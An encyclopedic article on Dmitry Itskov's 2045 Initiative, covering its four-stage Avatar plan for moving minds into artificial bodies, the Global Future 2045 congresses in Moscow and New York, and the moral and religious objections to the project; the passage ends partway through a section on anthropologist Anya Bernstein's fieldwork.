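# Dmitry Itskov's 2045 Initiative and the Global Future 2045 congresses

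## Dmitry Itskov and the four stages of the Avatar project

The 2045 Initiative is a non-profit movement that the Russian internet entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded in Moscow in February 2011, at first under the name Russia 2045. Its goal, which Itskov calls cybernetic immortality, is to let people outlive their biological bodies by moving their minds into artificial ones, with 2045 as the deadline. The technical plan, called the Avatar project, has four stages. The Initiative presented it at two international congresses, in Moscow in 2012 and in New York in 2013. The movement belongs to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death.

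### Itskov's career and motives

Itskov was born in 1980 and comes from Bryansk in western Russia. His parents were a director of musical theatre and a schoolteacher. He studied at the Plekhanov academy of economics in Moscow and went into online media, where his main company was New Media Stars. In a 2012 interview excerpted in Fight Aging!'s *An Interview With Dmitry Itskov of Russia 2045*, he listed his businesses as a few internet newspapers, an internet television channel, a blog service and an email service.

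He also reportedly ran large publicity campaigns for United Russia, the governing party, with Konstantin Rykov, a deputy in the State Duma. The source usually given for this claim is a June 2013 article in the Moscow newspaper Kommersant. In December 2009 the Russian president commended him for his part in an internet documentary called *War 08.08.08: The Art of Betrayal*. So he had experience promoting causes and some standing with the Russian state before he began pursuing immortality.

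Itskov's wealth is unclear, and "multimillionaire" is a safer label than "billionaire". Rubleva (2013), in *I, Robot*, calls him a billionaire but gives no sum. The Independent and Vice's *Russian Billionaire Dmitry Itskov Plans on Becoming Immortal by 2045* also call him a billionaire. In March 2016, The Telegraph gave a figure of "a reported £1bn" from his news-publishing company. The Moscow Times' *Tycoon Wants to Move Mind to Machine* uses "multimillionaire" in the text and "billionaire" in a picture caption. Itskov declined to discuss his wealth with the journalists he met in New York in March 2013, according to Digital Trends' *How one Russian millionaire wants to save the world … with immortal cyborgs*. He did disclose that he had spent about $3 million on promoting his vision by June 2013.

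His reasons for leaving business are known almost entirely from his own interviews. He told Rubleva that he was sitting in his office in 2005 when he realised that earning and spending money had begun to bore him and that he wanted to join "some large social project". He set up New Media Stars that same year, so if he remembered the date correctly, he was already bored when the company was starting, about six years before the movement began. MIT Technology Review (2013) dated the change later, to "a couple of years back", and described a "spiritual change" after which he stopped collecting $20,000 watches. He told Digital Trends that he had wanted to sell all his assets and work for the country, and that this wish coincided with an interest in life extension and a personal spiritual journey.

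These accounts do not contradict each other outright, and they agree that Itskov came to the subject as an organiser. The podcaster Nikola Danaylov interviewed him a few weeks after the Moscow congress. According to the short biography in *Dmitry Itskov* (Danaylov, 2012), he heard about life extension through cybernetic technology and immediately saw how he could use his experience and money to build a social movement around it.

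### The movement and its aims

Itskov founded Russia 2045 with a group of 15 scientists, philosophers and public figures. Timur Shchukin, a psychologist who coordinated the movement, gave that number in a summary circulated before an October 2012 seminar by NSMII RAN (2012), the Russian Academy of Sciences' council on the methodology of artificial intelligence. According to its website, as quoted by Vice, the movement aimed to develop technologies for moving a person's mind into a "more advanced nonbiological carrier" and for prolonging life, even indefinitely. The movement used "artificial carrier" to mean any non-biological body or brain meant to hold a person's mind.

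Itskov always presented the project as more than technical. In Itskov (2013), *Глобальное будущее и общественное движение «Россия 2045»* ("The Global Future and the Social Movement Russia 2045"), he named two main goals and insisted that each depended on the other. The first was to launch a very large research programme to remake human beings and their surroundings, with the transfer of consciousness as its ultimate task. The second was to deal with the social problems the programme would raise, and this included a spiritual transformation of people and a new type of society.

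Shchukin's summary of the organisation Itskov planned lists regional and foreign branches, a business incubator, a system of charitable funds and a party structure to carry the ideology into politics. Vice reported that Itskov had registered a party called Evolution 2045. By 2013 a fund named Global Future 2045 existed to collect donations for research on what Itskov called immortality technologies, and he was planning a research centre and an annual "Immortality" prize.

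The reported number of supporters grew from over 15,000 in 2012 to more than 20,000 in Vice's article and over 25,000 in Itskov's own 2013 account. These figures come from the movement and count people who signed up online. Itskov himself wrote that he hoped the movement would soon turn from an internet community of 25,000 into a real force.

The working staff was much smaller. New Atlas' *"Avatar" project aims for human immortality by 2045* reported Itskov's statement that he had hired 30 scientists. Itskov also said the movement had used its own resources to set up two research groups, one for the artificial body and the interfaces to control it, and the other for "reverse engineering" the brain, which means working out its design by studying how it operates. Tuchina (2012), in *Международный конгресс «Глобальное будущее 2045»* ("The International Congress Global Future 2045"), names the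 scientists who spoke for each line of work. Alexander Kaplan, a biologist who had founded Russia's first laboratory for brain-computer interfaces, belonged to the movement's initiative group. Vitaly Dunin-Barkovsky, founder of the Russian Association of Neuroinformatics, presented the brain-modelling project.

### Why 2045

The year 2045 comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist who spoke at both congresses. He predicts that the Singularity, his name for a time when machine intelligence transforms human life beyond recognition, will arrive that year. According to Robohub's summary of the forecast in *Global Future 2045 takes a hard look at today*, computers will have surpassed the human brain by then, and people may merge with their machines and live indefinitely. Itskov told Danaylov that he had not known the concept of the singularity at the outset.

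The Russian academics around him reached roughly the same date by another route. Tuchina says that the astrophysicist Alexander Panov and the Australian scholar Graeme Snooks independently found that the major transitions in the history of life and civilisation come faster and faster, with each phase lasting about a third as long as the one before. If one phase lasts 300 years, the next lasts 100, then 33, then 11, and all the later phases together take only 150 years, even if there are infinitely many of them. On a graph, the rate of transitions turns vertical at the end of that period, which Panov's extrapolation puts in the middle of the twenty-first century.

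Panov drew a different conclusion from Kurzweil's. He argued that evolution cannot keep accelerating in that way, so the old pattern has to break, and people will experience the break as crises that come closer and closer together. Shchukin adopted this darker view. The movement treated mid-century as a deadline because he expected civilisation to enter a phase of "dynamic chaos" by then, and to come out of it either into decline and ruin or at a new level of development.

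Observers have also linked the movement to Russian cosmism, which from the late nineteenth century combined the goals of defeating death and settling space. Its founder, the Moscow librarian Nikolai Fedorov, believed humanity's common task was to raise the dead through science, and the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked on spaceflight. The philosopher David Dubrovsky, an ally of Itskov's, drew on this tradition in *Кибернетическое бессмертие. Фантастика или научная проблема?* ("Cybernetic Immortality: Fantasy or Scientific Problem?"), where he called the movement's aim a scientific problem of about the same type as Tsiolkovsky's spaceflight.

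The phrase "cybernetic immortality" is older than the movement. Dubrovsky quotes it from the *Cybernetic Manifesto* by Valentin Turchin and Cliff Joslyn, who argued that the will to immortality is a natural continuation of the will to live.

### The four stages

Early versions of the plan called the stages Avatar, Body B, Re-Brain and Body D. Later versions used Avatar A, B, C and D. Russian texts often use the first four letters of the Russian alphabet (А, Б, В, Г), so "Avatar В" in a Russian text is the third stage, not the second.

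The fullest timetable is in the Initiative's video manifesto of 2012, whose text appears in Danaylov (2012), in *2045*. The Moscow Times printed a shorter version a year later, during the New York congress.

| Stage | What engineers would build | The person's own brain | Date in the 2012 manifesto | Date in June 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avatar A | A humanoid robot that its operator steers by thought | Stays in the living body | 2015–2020 | 2020 |
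| Avatar B | A life-support system for a brain, housed in a robot | Moves into the robot | 2020–2025 | 2025 |
| Avatar C | An artificial brain holding a transferred personality | Gives way to the artificial one | 2030–2035, first transfer attempt in 2035 | 2035 |
| Avatar D | A body like a hologram, or one made of nanorobots | No longer present | 2040–2050 | 2045 |

**Avatar A** depends on a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it, so that a person can control a machine or sense through it. The operator stays at home in an ordinary body while the robot acts somewhere else. Shchukin told the Moscow congress that the work had three parts: building the robot, building the interface, and working with the operator, because it is hard to control such a complex machine directly from the brain. The robot was to look exactly like a human being and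 have more abilities than a human body.

For the operator to feel what the robot touches, signals must also travel back. The manifesto sets a date of 2025 for robots that transmit all five senses completely, five years after the first Avatars were due. Itskov sounded more confident when he told Digital Trends that science could already transfer four senses and that the fifth, taste, would not be hard. New Atlas expected the first users to be people with physical disabilities, followed by workers in dangerous places and rescue crews. The manifesto predicts that the Avatar will become as popular as the car and eliminate business trips. The Avatar would not lengthen the operator's life, because the operator's body would keep ageing.

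In the second stage, **Avatar B**, surgeons would move the brain of a person close to death into a robot, where an artificial system would keep it alive and connect it to the outside world. Kaplan argued in Moscow that brain cells mostly die because the organs that supply them fail, and seldom from diseases of their own, so with proper support they might live far longer than the body. He suggested 200 to 300 years as a plausible guess. The interface from the first stage would become the key component of the new body, since a brain without nerves or muscles has no other way to act.

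The idea has precedents in animal experiments. Rubleva points to the Soviet physiologist Sergei Bryukhonenko, who in the 1920s built an artificial circulation machine that could keep a dog's head alive for nearly two hours. New Atlas mentions Robert White, who transplanted monkeys' heads in the 1970s. Those experiments kept the whole head, including the eyes, ears and skull, while Avatar B calls for only the brain.

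**Avatar C**, the third stage, replaces the person's brain, so the engineers have to understand how a brain works well enough to build another. In the first two stages the person's own living brain does the thinking, and the engineers only have to feed, protect and connect it, without knowing how it produces a mind. Shchukin's summary divides the third stage into two tasks. The first is to build a computer model of the human brain and psyche, and the second is to find a way of transferring a personality onto an artificial carrier, though the summary does not specify how.

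Researchers outside the movement call the nearest equivalent whole brain emulation, which means reproducing how a particular brain works in a computer, in enough detail that its mental processes continue there. This would probably involve a connectome, a map of the connections between a brain's neurons.

The movement thought this possible on philosophical grounds. NSMII RAN's seminar paper appeals to the principle that different physical materials can carry out the same function, which Shchukin and Dubrovsky call the isofunctionalism of systems. Dubrovsky gave the example of a false tooth, which does the work of the old one in another material. He saw no theoretical limit to such replacements, and therefore no barrier in principle to a mind on a non-biological base. But he did not think that copying information would be enough. A complete record of a person's brain on a chip, he wrote, would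 be no more a person than the same record printed in a book. The hard part would be to reproduce the self-organising activity that gives rise to conscious experience.

Dates for this stage vary more than for any other. In February 2012 Dunin-Barkovsky told the Moscow congress that his group hoped to have an adequate scheme of the brain by the end of 2015 and that a full-scale working model would probably follow no later than 2021. The manifesto, published within months, put the brain project, "ReBrain", at 2030–2035. The dates may differ partly because copying one person's brain requires more than a working model of the human brain in general.

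Press accounts have sometimes misdescribed Avatar C as well. Digital Trends called it a second brain transplant, this time with memory and personality intact, although the Initiative's plan has no transplant at that stage. Itskov imagined that the patient would be given an anaesthetic and then wake up in the new body with all their experience and knowledge preserved.

**Avatar D** would change only the body, since the mind would already run on an artificial base. Shchukin described bodies built on new principles, such as controllable matter or a "dynamic hologram". According to New Atlas, a hologram body could pass through walls or move at the speed of light, and a swarm of nanorobots could take whatever shape its owner wanted. Itskov told Digital Trends that people would travel by sending their consciousness to a body waiting elsewhere, perhaps on another planet, and that they would eat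 only for pleasure and for the memories.

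## The congresses in Moscow and New York, and what followed

The first congress took place in Moscow from 17 to 20 February 2012. Itskov called it Global Future 2045, or GF2045, and gave the same name to the New York congress of June 2013.

### Moscow, February 2012

Itskov was the general chair of the Moscow congress, which he organised with historians. Barry Rodrigue, a professor at the University of Southern Maine, was co-chairman. Akop Nazaretyan, director of the Eurasian Center for Big History and System Forecasting, co-chaired the organising committee. Big History treats the past as one continuous story, from the origin of the universe through the evolution of life to the present, and some of its practitioners try to extend the story into the future. Panov's argument about ever faster transitions belongs to this kind of history.

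Between 500 and 600 people attended. According to Itskov's video manifesto, they included more than 50 scientists, and one main goal of the meeting was to create a global network of researchers working towards transferring consciousness to an artificial carrier. Many of the speakers had come for other reasons. The International Big History Association lists its president, vice-president and secretary among the presenters, along with the Harvard astrophysicist Eric Chaisson. Kaplan, Dunin-Barkovsky and other technical speakers covered the work the Avatar project would need.

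On the last day of the 2012 congress, the speakers held a round table to write a resolution. According to Sociostudies' *On the February 17-20, 2012, International Congress "Global Future 2045" was held* (2012), they considered several documents, including a manifesto by Rodrigue and a resolution on immortality by Itskov. Participants could sign either or both.

Rodrigue's "Manifesto for a New Millennium" is about people whom new technology had left out, and it does not mention immortality, artificial bodies or the transfer of minds. By his figures, only about 2 billion of the world's 7 billion people had access to computers and information technology, and the rest also lacked such things as clean water, health care and basic education. He wanted global mechanisms to review and regulate new technologies, especially genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and he doubted that either state or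 corporate capitalism could bring about the change he hoped for. He also feared that innovation would become "an excuse for destroying the Earth". This was an awkward position for a co-chairman of a congress whose host was proposing a technological way out of the century's crises.

Sociostudies printed Rodrigue's text in full but not Itskov's, and gave no count of signatures for either. The choice of documents suggests that the organisers expected some academic guests to stop short of endorsing immortality, so the list of speakers in Moscow is a poor guide to how many scholars supported Itskov's aim.

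Attendees disagreed about the value of the congress. Kurzweil praised it. The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who was the Initiative's science director by the time of the New York congress, also approved, though with reservations. Danila Medvedev, a Russian transhumanist and a founder of the cryonics company KrioRus, thought it had produced nothing groundbreaking. His view deserves some weight because he shared the Initiative's general aim. But the congress was called to recruit scientists and discuss strategy, so it could have been useful to Itskov without any new results.

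Itskov continued to seek publicity after the Moscow congress. In May 2012 he and his colleagues showed a humanoid robot made in his likeness, which was still early in development. The same year he sent an open letter to the people on Forbes's list of the world's richest, asking them to join him in developing technologies to prolong life.

### New York, June 2013

The second congress took place on 15 and 16 June 2013 in Alice Tully Hall at Lincoln Center. MIT Technology Review reported 1,089 seats and more than 230 journalists, so journalists would have made up at least a fifth of the audience even if the hall was full.

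The organisers published a preliminary programme in March, reproduced in The Kurzweil Library's *Global Future 2045* (2013). They described the congress's purpose as a new evolutionary strategy for humanity, which would require a spiritual revolution and a scientific and technological one. Three of the seven themes corresponded to Avatar A, B and C. The others were the crises facing civilisation, "evolutionary transhumanism", consciousness, and a dialogue between science and spiritual traditions. The organisers also promised live demonstrations of robots that looked almost exactly like people.

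The cost of the event is unclear. MIT Technology Review put it at $3 million, including payments to speakers. The Moscow Times reported that Itskov had spent $3 million on promoting his vision, and Vice that he had spent that sum of his own money on the whole Initiative, without outside funding. If either of these broader accounts is right, the New York congress cost less than $3 million, because the total would also include Moscow. Members of the public could register online. In *Global Future 2045 Congress in New York Gives 10% Off*, Danaylov (2013) offered readers of his blog a 10% discount, or 20% if they registered by 6 May, but did not state the full price.

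Itskov opened the first day, and the British author James Martin followed with a survey of coming disasters. Martin, who died nine days after the talk, had written many books on computing and founded the Oxford Martin School to study global problems. He warned of a "gigafamine", a food shortage that would kill more than a billion people by mid-century, and compared the Earth to a lifeboat too small for everyone (Dambrot, 2013, *The world according to Itskov*). He also listed possible remedies, including cheaper solar power, small nuclear reactors and genetic engineering.

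These warnings supported Itskov's case for artificial bodies. Vice's reporter thought that, apart from long life, their main selling point was that they could survive the catastrophes on Martin's list. Peter Diamandis, whose X Prize Foundation runs technology competitions, was more optimistic and told the audience that every problem is a chance to create something new. The Moscow Times reported that Itskov wanted governments and the United Nations to work towards a shared goal, while Diamandis doubted that any existing system of government could keep up with the pace of change and trusted free enterprise instead.

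Much of the programme was about the brain. According to Koene's *Review of GF2045-2013 in New York*, the Initiative drew on its network of scientific advisers and contacts for a series of talks on brain prostheses and whole brain emulation. The speakers included the geneticist George Church of Harvard, the neuroscientist Ed Boyden of MIT, the connectome researcher Ken Hayworth, and Theodore Berger of the University of Southern California, who received a standing ovation for his work on an implant to restore memory. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, also spoke, as did the biotechnology executive Martine Rothblatt and the philosopher and neuroscientist Anders Sandberg. The historical side of the Moscow congress, represented by Nazaretyan and Panov, now took up much less of the programme. Robert Thurman, a professor of Buddhist studies at Columbia University, opened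 an interfaith panel whose members included a Hindu yoga master, a rabbi, a Tibetan lama and a retired Orthodox archbishop.

Two of these scientists, Church and Boyden, had been at the White House two months earlier for the launch of the BRAIN Initiative, a $100 million government programme to map the brain. MIT Technology Review suggested that researchers with such expensive goals might also need patrons like Itskov. Berger told the magazine that Itskov had begun courting him only a couple of months before the congress and that the two had "hit it off". Dillow and Krasnove (2013) wrote in *This is what the world will look like In 2045* that the speakers lent the event intellectual weight, but that speaking there was not a blanket endorsement of the Avatar project.

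### Who was advertised and who spoke

Global Future 2045's *Acknowledgements*, in the proceedings, thanks 35 "Congress Speakers", at least two of whom gave no talk. David Hanson, an American robot designer and former Disney sculptor, was on the list of speakers that The Kurzweil Library carried in May. He and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was not on that list, were later due to present Adam Z1, a toy-like robot intended to play and learn like a small child. Dambrot said they did not speak because of a scheduling conflict, but Hanson said Itskov had cancelled their talk because of the unfinished robotic head described below. Hanson's account is the better evidence because he was directly involved. Hanson and Goertzel discussed their work informally with people at the congress and showed Adam Z1 to a few of them afterwards.

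The third doubtful name is Roger Penrose, the British mathematical physicist, who also appears in the acknowledgements but not in the May announcement. Koene goes through the programme talk by talk and mentions Penrose only as a collaborator of Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist who spoke about uploading consciousness by quantum teleportation. So Penrose probably did not speak.

### The android and the prosthetic hand

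Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist from Osaka, brought a life-size copy of himself, which he calls a Geminoid. It sat on stage moving its lips, nodding and shifting its eyes while a hidden loudspeaker played his voice. The Moscow Times wrote that from ten rows back it could pass for a person, apart from its stiff posture and oddly spread hands. MIT Technology Review's reporter at first took it for Ishiguro pretending to be a robot. Ishiguro attributed the effect to small unconscious movements, such as blinking, lowering the chin and swaying slightly, which he had added one by one. The arms and legs did not move. Such a robot cost about $100,000.

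Ishiguro used the Geminoid to meet students at an institute two hours from his laboratory, controlling it over the internet and watching them through a webcam. He told the audience that the institute refused to pay him for the days he sent the android. He also showed the Telenoid, a much simpler robot with a roughly human form, and conceded that it might be better than the Geminoid because people can project something of their own onto it.

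Nigel Ackland, who had lost his right arm in a metal-smelting accident in 2006, demonstrated a bebionic3 prosthetic hand that its British manufacturer, RSLSteeper, had given him. In his first public speech, he said that he had felt it was "game over" after the accident, and that about a year with the hand had made his life "extraordinary". He tied his shoelaces with it on stage, and the audience gave him a standing ovation.

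Neither device was an Avatar A, because neither took commands from the brain. The bebionic3 is myoelectric, meaning it picks up electrical signals from muscles, in this case those remaining in Ackland's arm. Dillow and Krasnove mistakenly called it a "mind-controlled prosthesis" in Fortune. Vice reported that Ackland could feel nothing through its fingers. The Geminoid had the human appearance that Itskov wanted, but it had no artificial intelligence, and its operator controlled it remotely by ordinary means. Itskov nevertheless told Vice that a primitive avatar was just a matter of combining existing technologies, and that he expected to have working ones within seven years.

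### The robotic head

The main attraction was supposed to be a robotic head of Itskov, which he had commissioned from Hanson. It was advertised before the congress as the world's most human-like android. Hanson said it had 36 motors to move the face, high-resolution sensors in the eyes, and a skin of Frubber, his spongy polymer. It would make eye contact, recognise faces and hold a natural spoken conversation. The New York Times ran a long article by David Segal, with photographs of the work in progress.

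Frank Tobe, who publishes a robotics newsletter, described what happened next in Robohub's *World's most human-like android wasn't unveiled at GF2045* (2013). The organisers moved Hanson's talk from the first day to the second, and when he had still not arrived, they extended the other talks and discussions. He came at half past five on the second afternoon with his wife and child, and staff hurried the family into a room beside the stage. Tobe saw no head and no box large enough to hold one. At six o'clock Itskov gave his closing speech without mentioning the missed unveiling.

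The head had reached New York, but MIT Technology Review reported that it arrived late and stayed backstage, and that Itskov was apparently dissatisfied with its realism. "He paid a lot of money for it," his spokeswoman told the magazine, adding that it should have been ready weeks before. In a statement afterwards, Itskov said the head had arrived "in a much too premature condition to show to the public". He called failure "a part of the road to success" and hoped to show something very soon.

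Hanson apologised by email to Robohub. He wrote that he and his team had worked through Friday and Saturday nights and arrived in New York on Sunday afternoon, but that finishing in time had "proved impossible". He said he understood Itskov's decision, though it was "heartbreaking" to miss the deadline. Some scientists at the congress told Vice that this was typical of Hanson, whom they regarded as an artist. Itskov told the same reporter that he himself was responsible for disappointing the audience. He would not disclose what the head had cost, and he never unveiled it.

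Vice took the delay as a sign of how audacious Itskov's timetable was. The head was meant to be only the outer shell of an Avatar A, without a brain-computer interface, and its technology was the most advanced of any part of the plan. But one contractor's late delivery is weak evidence about whether minds can move into machines.

### How the press and the audience judged New York

Press coverage ranged from mockery to enthusiasm. Before travelling to the congress, MIT Technology Review's reporter telephoned the American Psychiatric Association to ask whether wanting to become a machine was a recognised mental disturbance. He compared the programme to a religious service, with predictions of disaster followed by the promise of a peaceful, undying life, and worried that respected academics had been "bamboozled" into taking part. Dillow and Krasnove wrote a much friendlier article for Fortune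 about six of the speakers' predictions, including brain implants connected to the cloud. The Moscow Times reported that Itskov's timetable looked unrealistic given the experts' own testimony, but valued the congress as a rare public discussion of questions that technology would raise.

In Robohub, Tobe complained that the media had headlined androids and life without death and ignored Itskov's stated purpose, which was to raise concern about scientific progress that takes no account of a possible loss of humanity. Itskov did tell the congress that he wanted to open the future to public discussion and avoid any scenario that could do harm. But the emphasis on immortality also came from the organisers and speakers. Kurzweil's keynote was titled "Immortality by 2045", the organisers had built up expectations of the head, and Itskov told MIT Technology Review that not dying was a human right.

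David Peins, who ran an educational robotics company, admitted in Robohub's *Dreaming of Robot Avatars* (2013) that before attending he had thought a conference about immortality somewhat egotistical. The scientific work on show and the speakers' optimism gave him a better impression, but he found that the day dragged and suspected the organisers of stalling until the head arrived. He also complained that they had led people to expect thorough recordings of the talks, so that nobody would need to make their own, and then had not provided them. Volunteers later transcribed talks for the proceedings.

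Koene, the Initiative's science director, was more positive than any of the reporters. He wrote that the speakers had shown the Avatar project to be feasible, at least in principle. But he was reviewing his own organisation's event, and this is a much weaker claim than that the project can meet the dates in Itskov's plan.

### After 2013

Itskov meant the New York congress to bring in money. That March he told reporters about a new company that he would formally announce there. According to *How would you like to invest in immortality* (Dillow, 2013), investors would pay for research into neuroscience and consciousness, and the earliest would be first to get the technology when it matured, which Itskov expected in the 2040s. MIT Technology Review reported that he planned to raise several hundred million dollars.

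Koene did not name such a company in his account of the next steps, written within months of the congress. He announced that the Initiative would open its scientific network to researchers worldwide, and he invited businesses to join a clinical research network for a "full-body prosthesis", for which a project plan was ready. Philanthropists would pay at first, and profitable investment would come later. It is not clear how much money the Initiative raised or whether the clinical network ever began work.

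Vice described GF2045 as an annual event, as did Dillow and Krasnove. But there is no record of a third congress, and it is unclear whether Itskov ever made firm plans for one.

Itskov returned to wide public attention in March 2016, when the BBC's science series Horizon broadcast a film about him. He said in it that his ultimate goal was still "to transfer someone's personality into the new artificial carrier". By then the manifesto's period for Avatar A had begun. The film is the last activity of his or the Initiative's that can be dated with confidence. There is no later record of either, and no record of an announcement that the Initiative had closed, so it is unknown whether it still operates in some form.

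## The argument for ending death, and the moral and religious objections

Itskov's case for cybernetic immortality began as a personal worry. According to Segal's *Salvation, through avatars* (2013), at 25 he started imagining what he might regret as an old man, such as the instruments he had never learned and the books he had never read. A lifespan of about 80 years came to seem far too short. His later public case was much more about society than about himself.

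### Itskov's case

The argument starts from the crises that speakers at both congresses described. Itskov told Digital Trends that all of humanity's present problems come from human nature, meaning the body and consciousness. Dubrovsky similarly traced the ecological crisis, in New York, to excesses that human biology encourages. Itskov's movement and its academic partners used the term "anthropological crisis" in a call for papers for an October 2013 conference in Krasnoyarsk. They wrote that consumer civilisation was heading quickly into a dead end, and that nobody could yet see a force strong enough to turn it round.

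If the cause lies in human nature, ordinary reform cannot be enough, because it leaves people as they are. Itskov thought the politicians in charge of sustainable development planned on too small a scale and for too short a time. He argued that giving people new bodies would change infrastructure and the way people think, and so might achieve more.

Itskov wanted a spiritual revolution as well as a technical one. In March 2013 he and his allies, including Kurzweil and Diamandis, called for both in an open letter to Ban Ki-moon, the secretary-general of the United Nations. Koene explained the spiritual revolution as a rise in public consciousness and in people's regard for safe and beneficial technology. The technical revolution matters because, as Itskov told Segal, minds cannot "evolve" while most people are struggling to survive.

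The argument's moral premise is that humans have a right not to die, which Itskov asserted in 2013. This goes further than the ordinary right to life, which forbids killing, because it would also oblige society to develop and supply the means of staying alive.

The artificial body would not age, and Itskov expected it to end world hunger because it would need maintenance but no food. People who no longer had to fight for survival could turn to improving themselves. In his opening speech in New York, quoted in Digital Trends' *Land of the God-Men*, he promised a world with "no death, no hunger, no wars", in which everybody would concentrate on "spiritual self-improvement".

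The claim that artificial bodies would bring peace is the weakest part of the argument. Robots need energy, spare parts and repairs, and people could fight over these as they now fight over land and water. Many wars have also had little to do with hunger. Itskov could answer that this is why he also wanted a spiritual revolution, but peace would then depend on a change of heart that engineers cannot deliver by a set date. He seems to have allowed for failure, since Robohub reported that he told the congress people must strive to improve life for everyone whatever happened by 2045.

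Koene also drew on evolution. Natural selection, he wrote, kills individuals who do not already suit their surroundings, rather than helping them adapt, and keeps the lucky ones. Genes survive this process, but persons, families, love and friendship are mostly lost. People already use engineering, from spears to pacemakers, to escape some of this. Koene wanted to do the same for the brain, which doctors can hardly repair, by moving the mind onto a substrate that engineers could inspect, restore and adapt to new conditions.

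He is right that natural selection is wasteful and operates regardless of the suffering it causes. But his comparison supports engineered change in general, so someone could accept it and still prefer vaccines, new organs or gene therapy to an artificial brain.

The same is true of an argument by Rothblatt, whose company, United Therapeutics, makes treatments for heart and lung disease. She told the New York congress that biotechnologists are already trying to end death, although it is taboo to admit it. She argued that they aim to cure diseases, and that because disease causes most deaths, curing every disease would end all deaths except those that are violent, accidental or wanted. Rothblatt also told Segal that people had called liver and kidney transplants "totally crazy" in the early 1960s, and that surgeons now transplanted organs into about 400 people a day. That history is a good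 reason not to dismiss an idea because people ridicule it, but a kidney transplant leaves the patient's brain in place, while the third stage of Itskov's plan would replace it.

### Who would get the artificial bodies

In the summer of 2012, Itskov made the project look like a scheme for the rich by writing to the 1,226 people on Forbes's list of billionaires to ask for money. He put their combined fortune at $4.6 trillion. Phoenix New Times' *We're Doomed* reprinted the letter in full. Itskov told the billionaires that many of them had damaged their health to get rich, and that medicine could still only delay their deaths. He said they could now pay for "the extension of your own life up to immortality" and at the same time found a profitable new industry. He offered sceptics a discussion with leading scientists and said he would coordinate any billionaire's "personal immortality project"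 free of charge.

Popular Science's *Billionaires* (2012) compared the offer to a comic book plot, but said it was better for a billionaire to fund science than to chase another billion. Cook's *Man Invents Immortality!* (2012), published on a Catholic website, noted that Itskov himself did not seem to be on Forbes's list of Russian billionaires, and advised would-be immortals to be careful with their money. Cook also mentioned that the actor Steven Seagal had written an open letter asking Vladimir Putin to back the project.

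By March 2013 no billionaire had publicly given anything, according to Digital Trends, and Itskov's letter to billionaires had left the Initiative with an elitist reputation. Itskov called this a misconception. Before he wrote the letter, he had said in an April 2012 press release that the technology should be affordable for all people, "not just for the elite and the military". The release, printed in RoboticsTomorrow's *Dalai Lama Supports 2045's Avatar Project* (2012), contrasted his aims with an American military plan for robot soldiers.

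His next plan still put the rich first. He admitted to Dillow that he had been naive to think people would support the idea as soon as they heard it was possible, and that he now needed a business case. The new company would put all its profits back into research for ten years before paying its investors, whose main reward would be getting the technology first. If they were responsible for bringing it to everybody, he asked, "why don't they get their artificial bodies first?" He repeated the pitch on stage in New York, telling businessmen that such research could save people who were dying at that moment, and that backers could one day have their own avatars.

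Itskov expected mass production to make artificial bodies cheaper, as it does other goods. He also assumed that charities that now feed, clothe and heal the poor would switch to making and distributing cheap bodies. At the congress, Kurzweil said that "only the rich have these technologies when they don't work," and gave the example of mobile phones, which twenty years earlier had worked badly and belonged only to the rich.

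The comparison with mobile phones is only partly reassuring. The first people to have their brains moved into robots would take a far greater risk than the first phone buyers did, so going first might be a disadvantage. But people who cannot afford a new body may die before the price falls, whereas those who could not afford a phone in 1993 only had to wait. The promise of access for all also depends on charities providing robot bodies to everyone who needs one, which they have not managed to do with food.

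### Religious support and opposition

The April 2012 press release announced that the Initiative had received "the blessing and support" of the Dalai Lama, whom Itskov had visited at his home in Dharamsala, northern India. According to the release, the Dalai Lama also thought an artificial brain could be attainable. His quoted words are more cautious. He said that science had studied matter thoroughly but not the mind, and that the project was "helpful to get more knowledge". He asked for the experiments to be done with responsibility and respect for life. He did not endorse immortality or the transfer of a person into a machine in any of these quotations.

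He also seems to think of the mind differently from the Initiative. At a meeting in October 2022, reported by the office of His Holiness the 14th Dalai Lama (2022), he said that the mind "is not a product of the brain" and is a separate entity. He was not talking about Itskov's project, but if he is right, building an artificial brain would not by itself produce or capture a mind.

Itskov wanted religious leaders to take part, and he told RoboticsTomorrow that humanity's transition to a new phase needed a bridge between them and scientists. The interfaith panel in New York was part of that effort. In a separate talk, the yoga master Swami Vishnudevananda Giri discussed moving consciousness to another carrier from the perspective of Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy. During this part of the programme, Digital Trends' reporter saw people take out their laptops, and a group in the next seats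 laughed openly at the speakers.

Archbishop Lazar Puhalo, the panel's Orthodox member, who had a background in neurobiology and physics, told the congress that "a lot of this stuff can't be done". The Moscow Times reported that he also doubted it should be done, because immortality would be "deathly boring" and because much of what makes people human is in their bodies and might be impossible to build into machines. Itskov conceded that people would lose part of the human experience, though he thought the loss was worth it. "We're always losing something for what we're doing," he said. But he told Segal that engineers could design an artificial body to receive any sensation, including those of sex.

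D. Joy Riley of the Tennessee Center for Bioethics & Culture made a more theological objection in an article for the ERLC, the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention. Christians believe that God made human beings in his own image and took on a human body in Christ, so humans have nothing higher to become. Riley therefore called it "flawed thinking" to try to save humanity by making people less human. She quoted the theologian Paul Ramsey, who had called such self-modification "a project for the suicide of the species". She also had a political objection to the letter to Ban Ki-moon, which she saw as a self-selected group's attempt to have governments impose its utopia on everyone else.

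Only people who share her religious premises will accept her theological argument, but her political argument does not depend on those premises. Itskov said he wanted public discussion, yet he also wanted the United Nations to adopt a goal that he and his advisers had already chosen.

Transhumanists in Russia have been in open conflict with the Orthodox Church. Public Books' *Can Anthropology Look to the Future?* mentions the clergy's strong disapproval of cryonics, which is freezing the dead in the hope that doctors will one day revive them. But some of the Russians who most want to abolish death are Orthodox Christians.

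### Bernstein's fieldwork and the charge of "techno-religion"

These Christians are the modern followers of Fedorov, the librarian who wanted science to raise the dead. Anya Bernstein, an anthropologist at Harvard, studied both them and the transhumanists. She described her research in *Anya Bernstein*, an interview with Kuchinov for the magazine Sreda. In the summer of 2013 she visited KrioRus, the only cryonics company she knew of outside the United States, and its staff advised her to include the Fedorovians. She spent a year and a half on fieldwork with transhumanists. According to Harvard University's *Anya Bernstein*, her book also covers owners of large technology firms, scientists who study ageing, and amateur neurotechnology enthusiasts.

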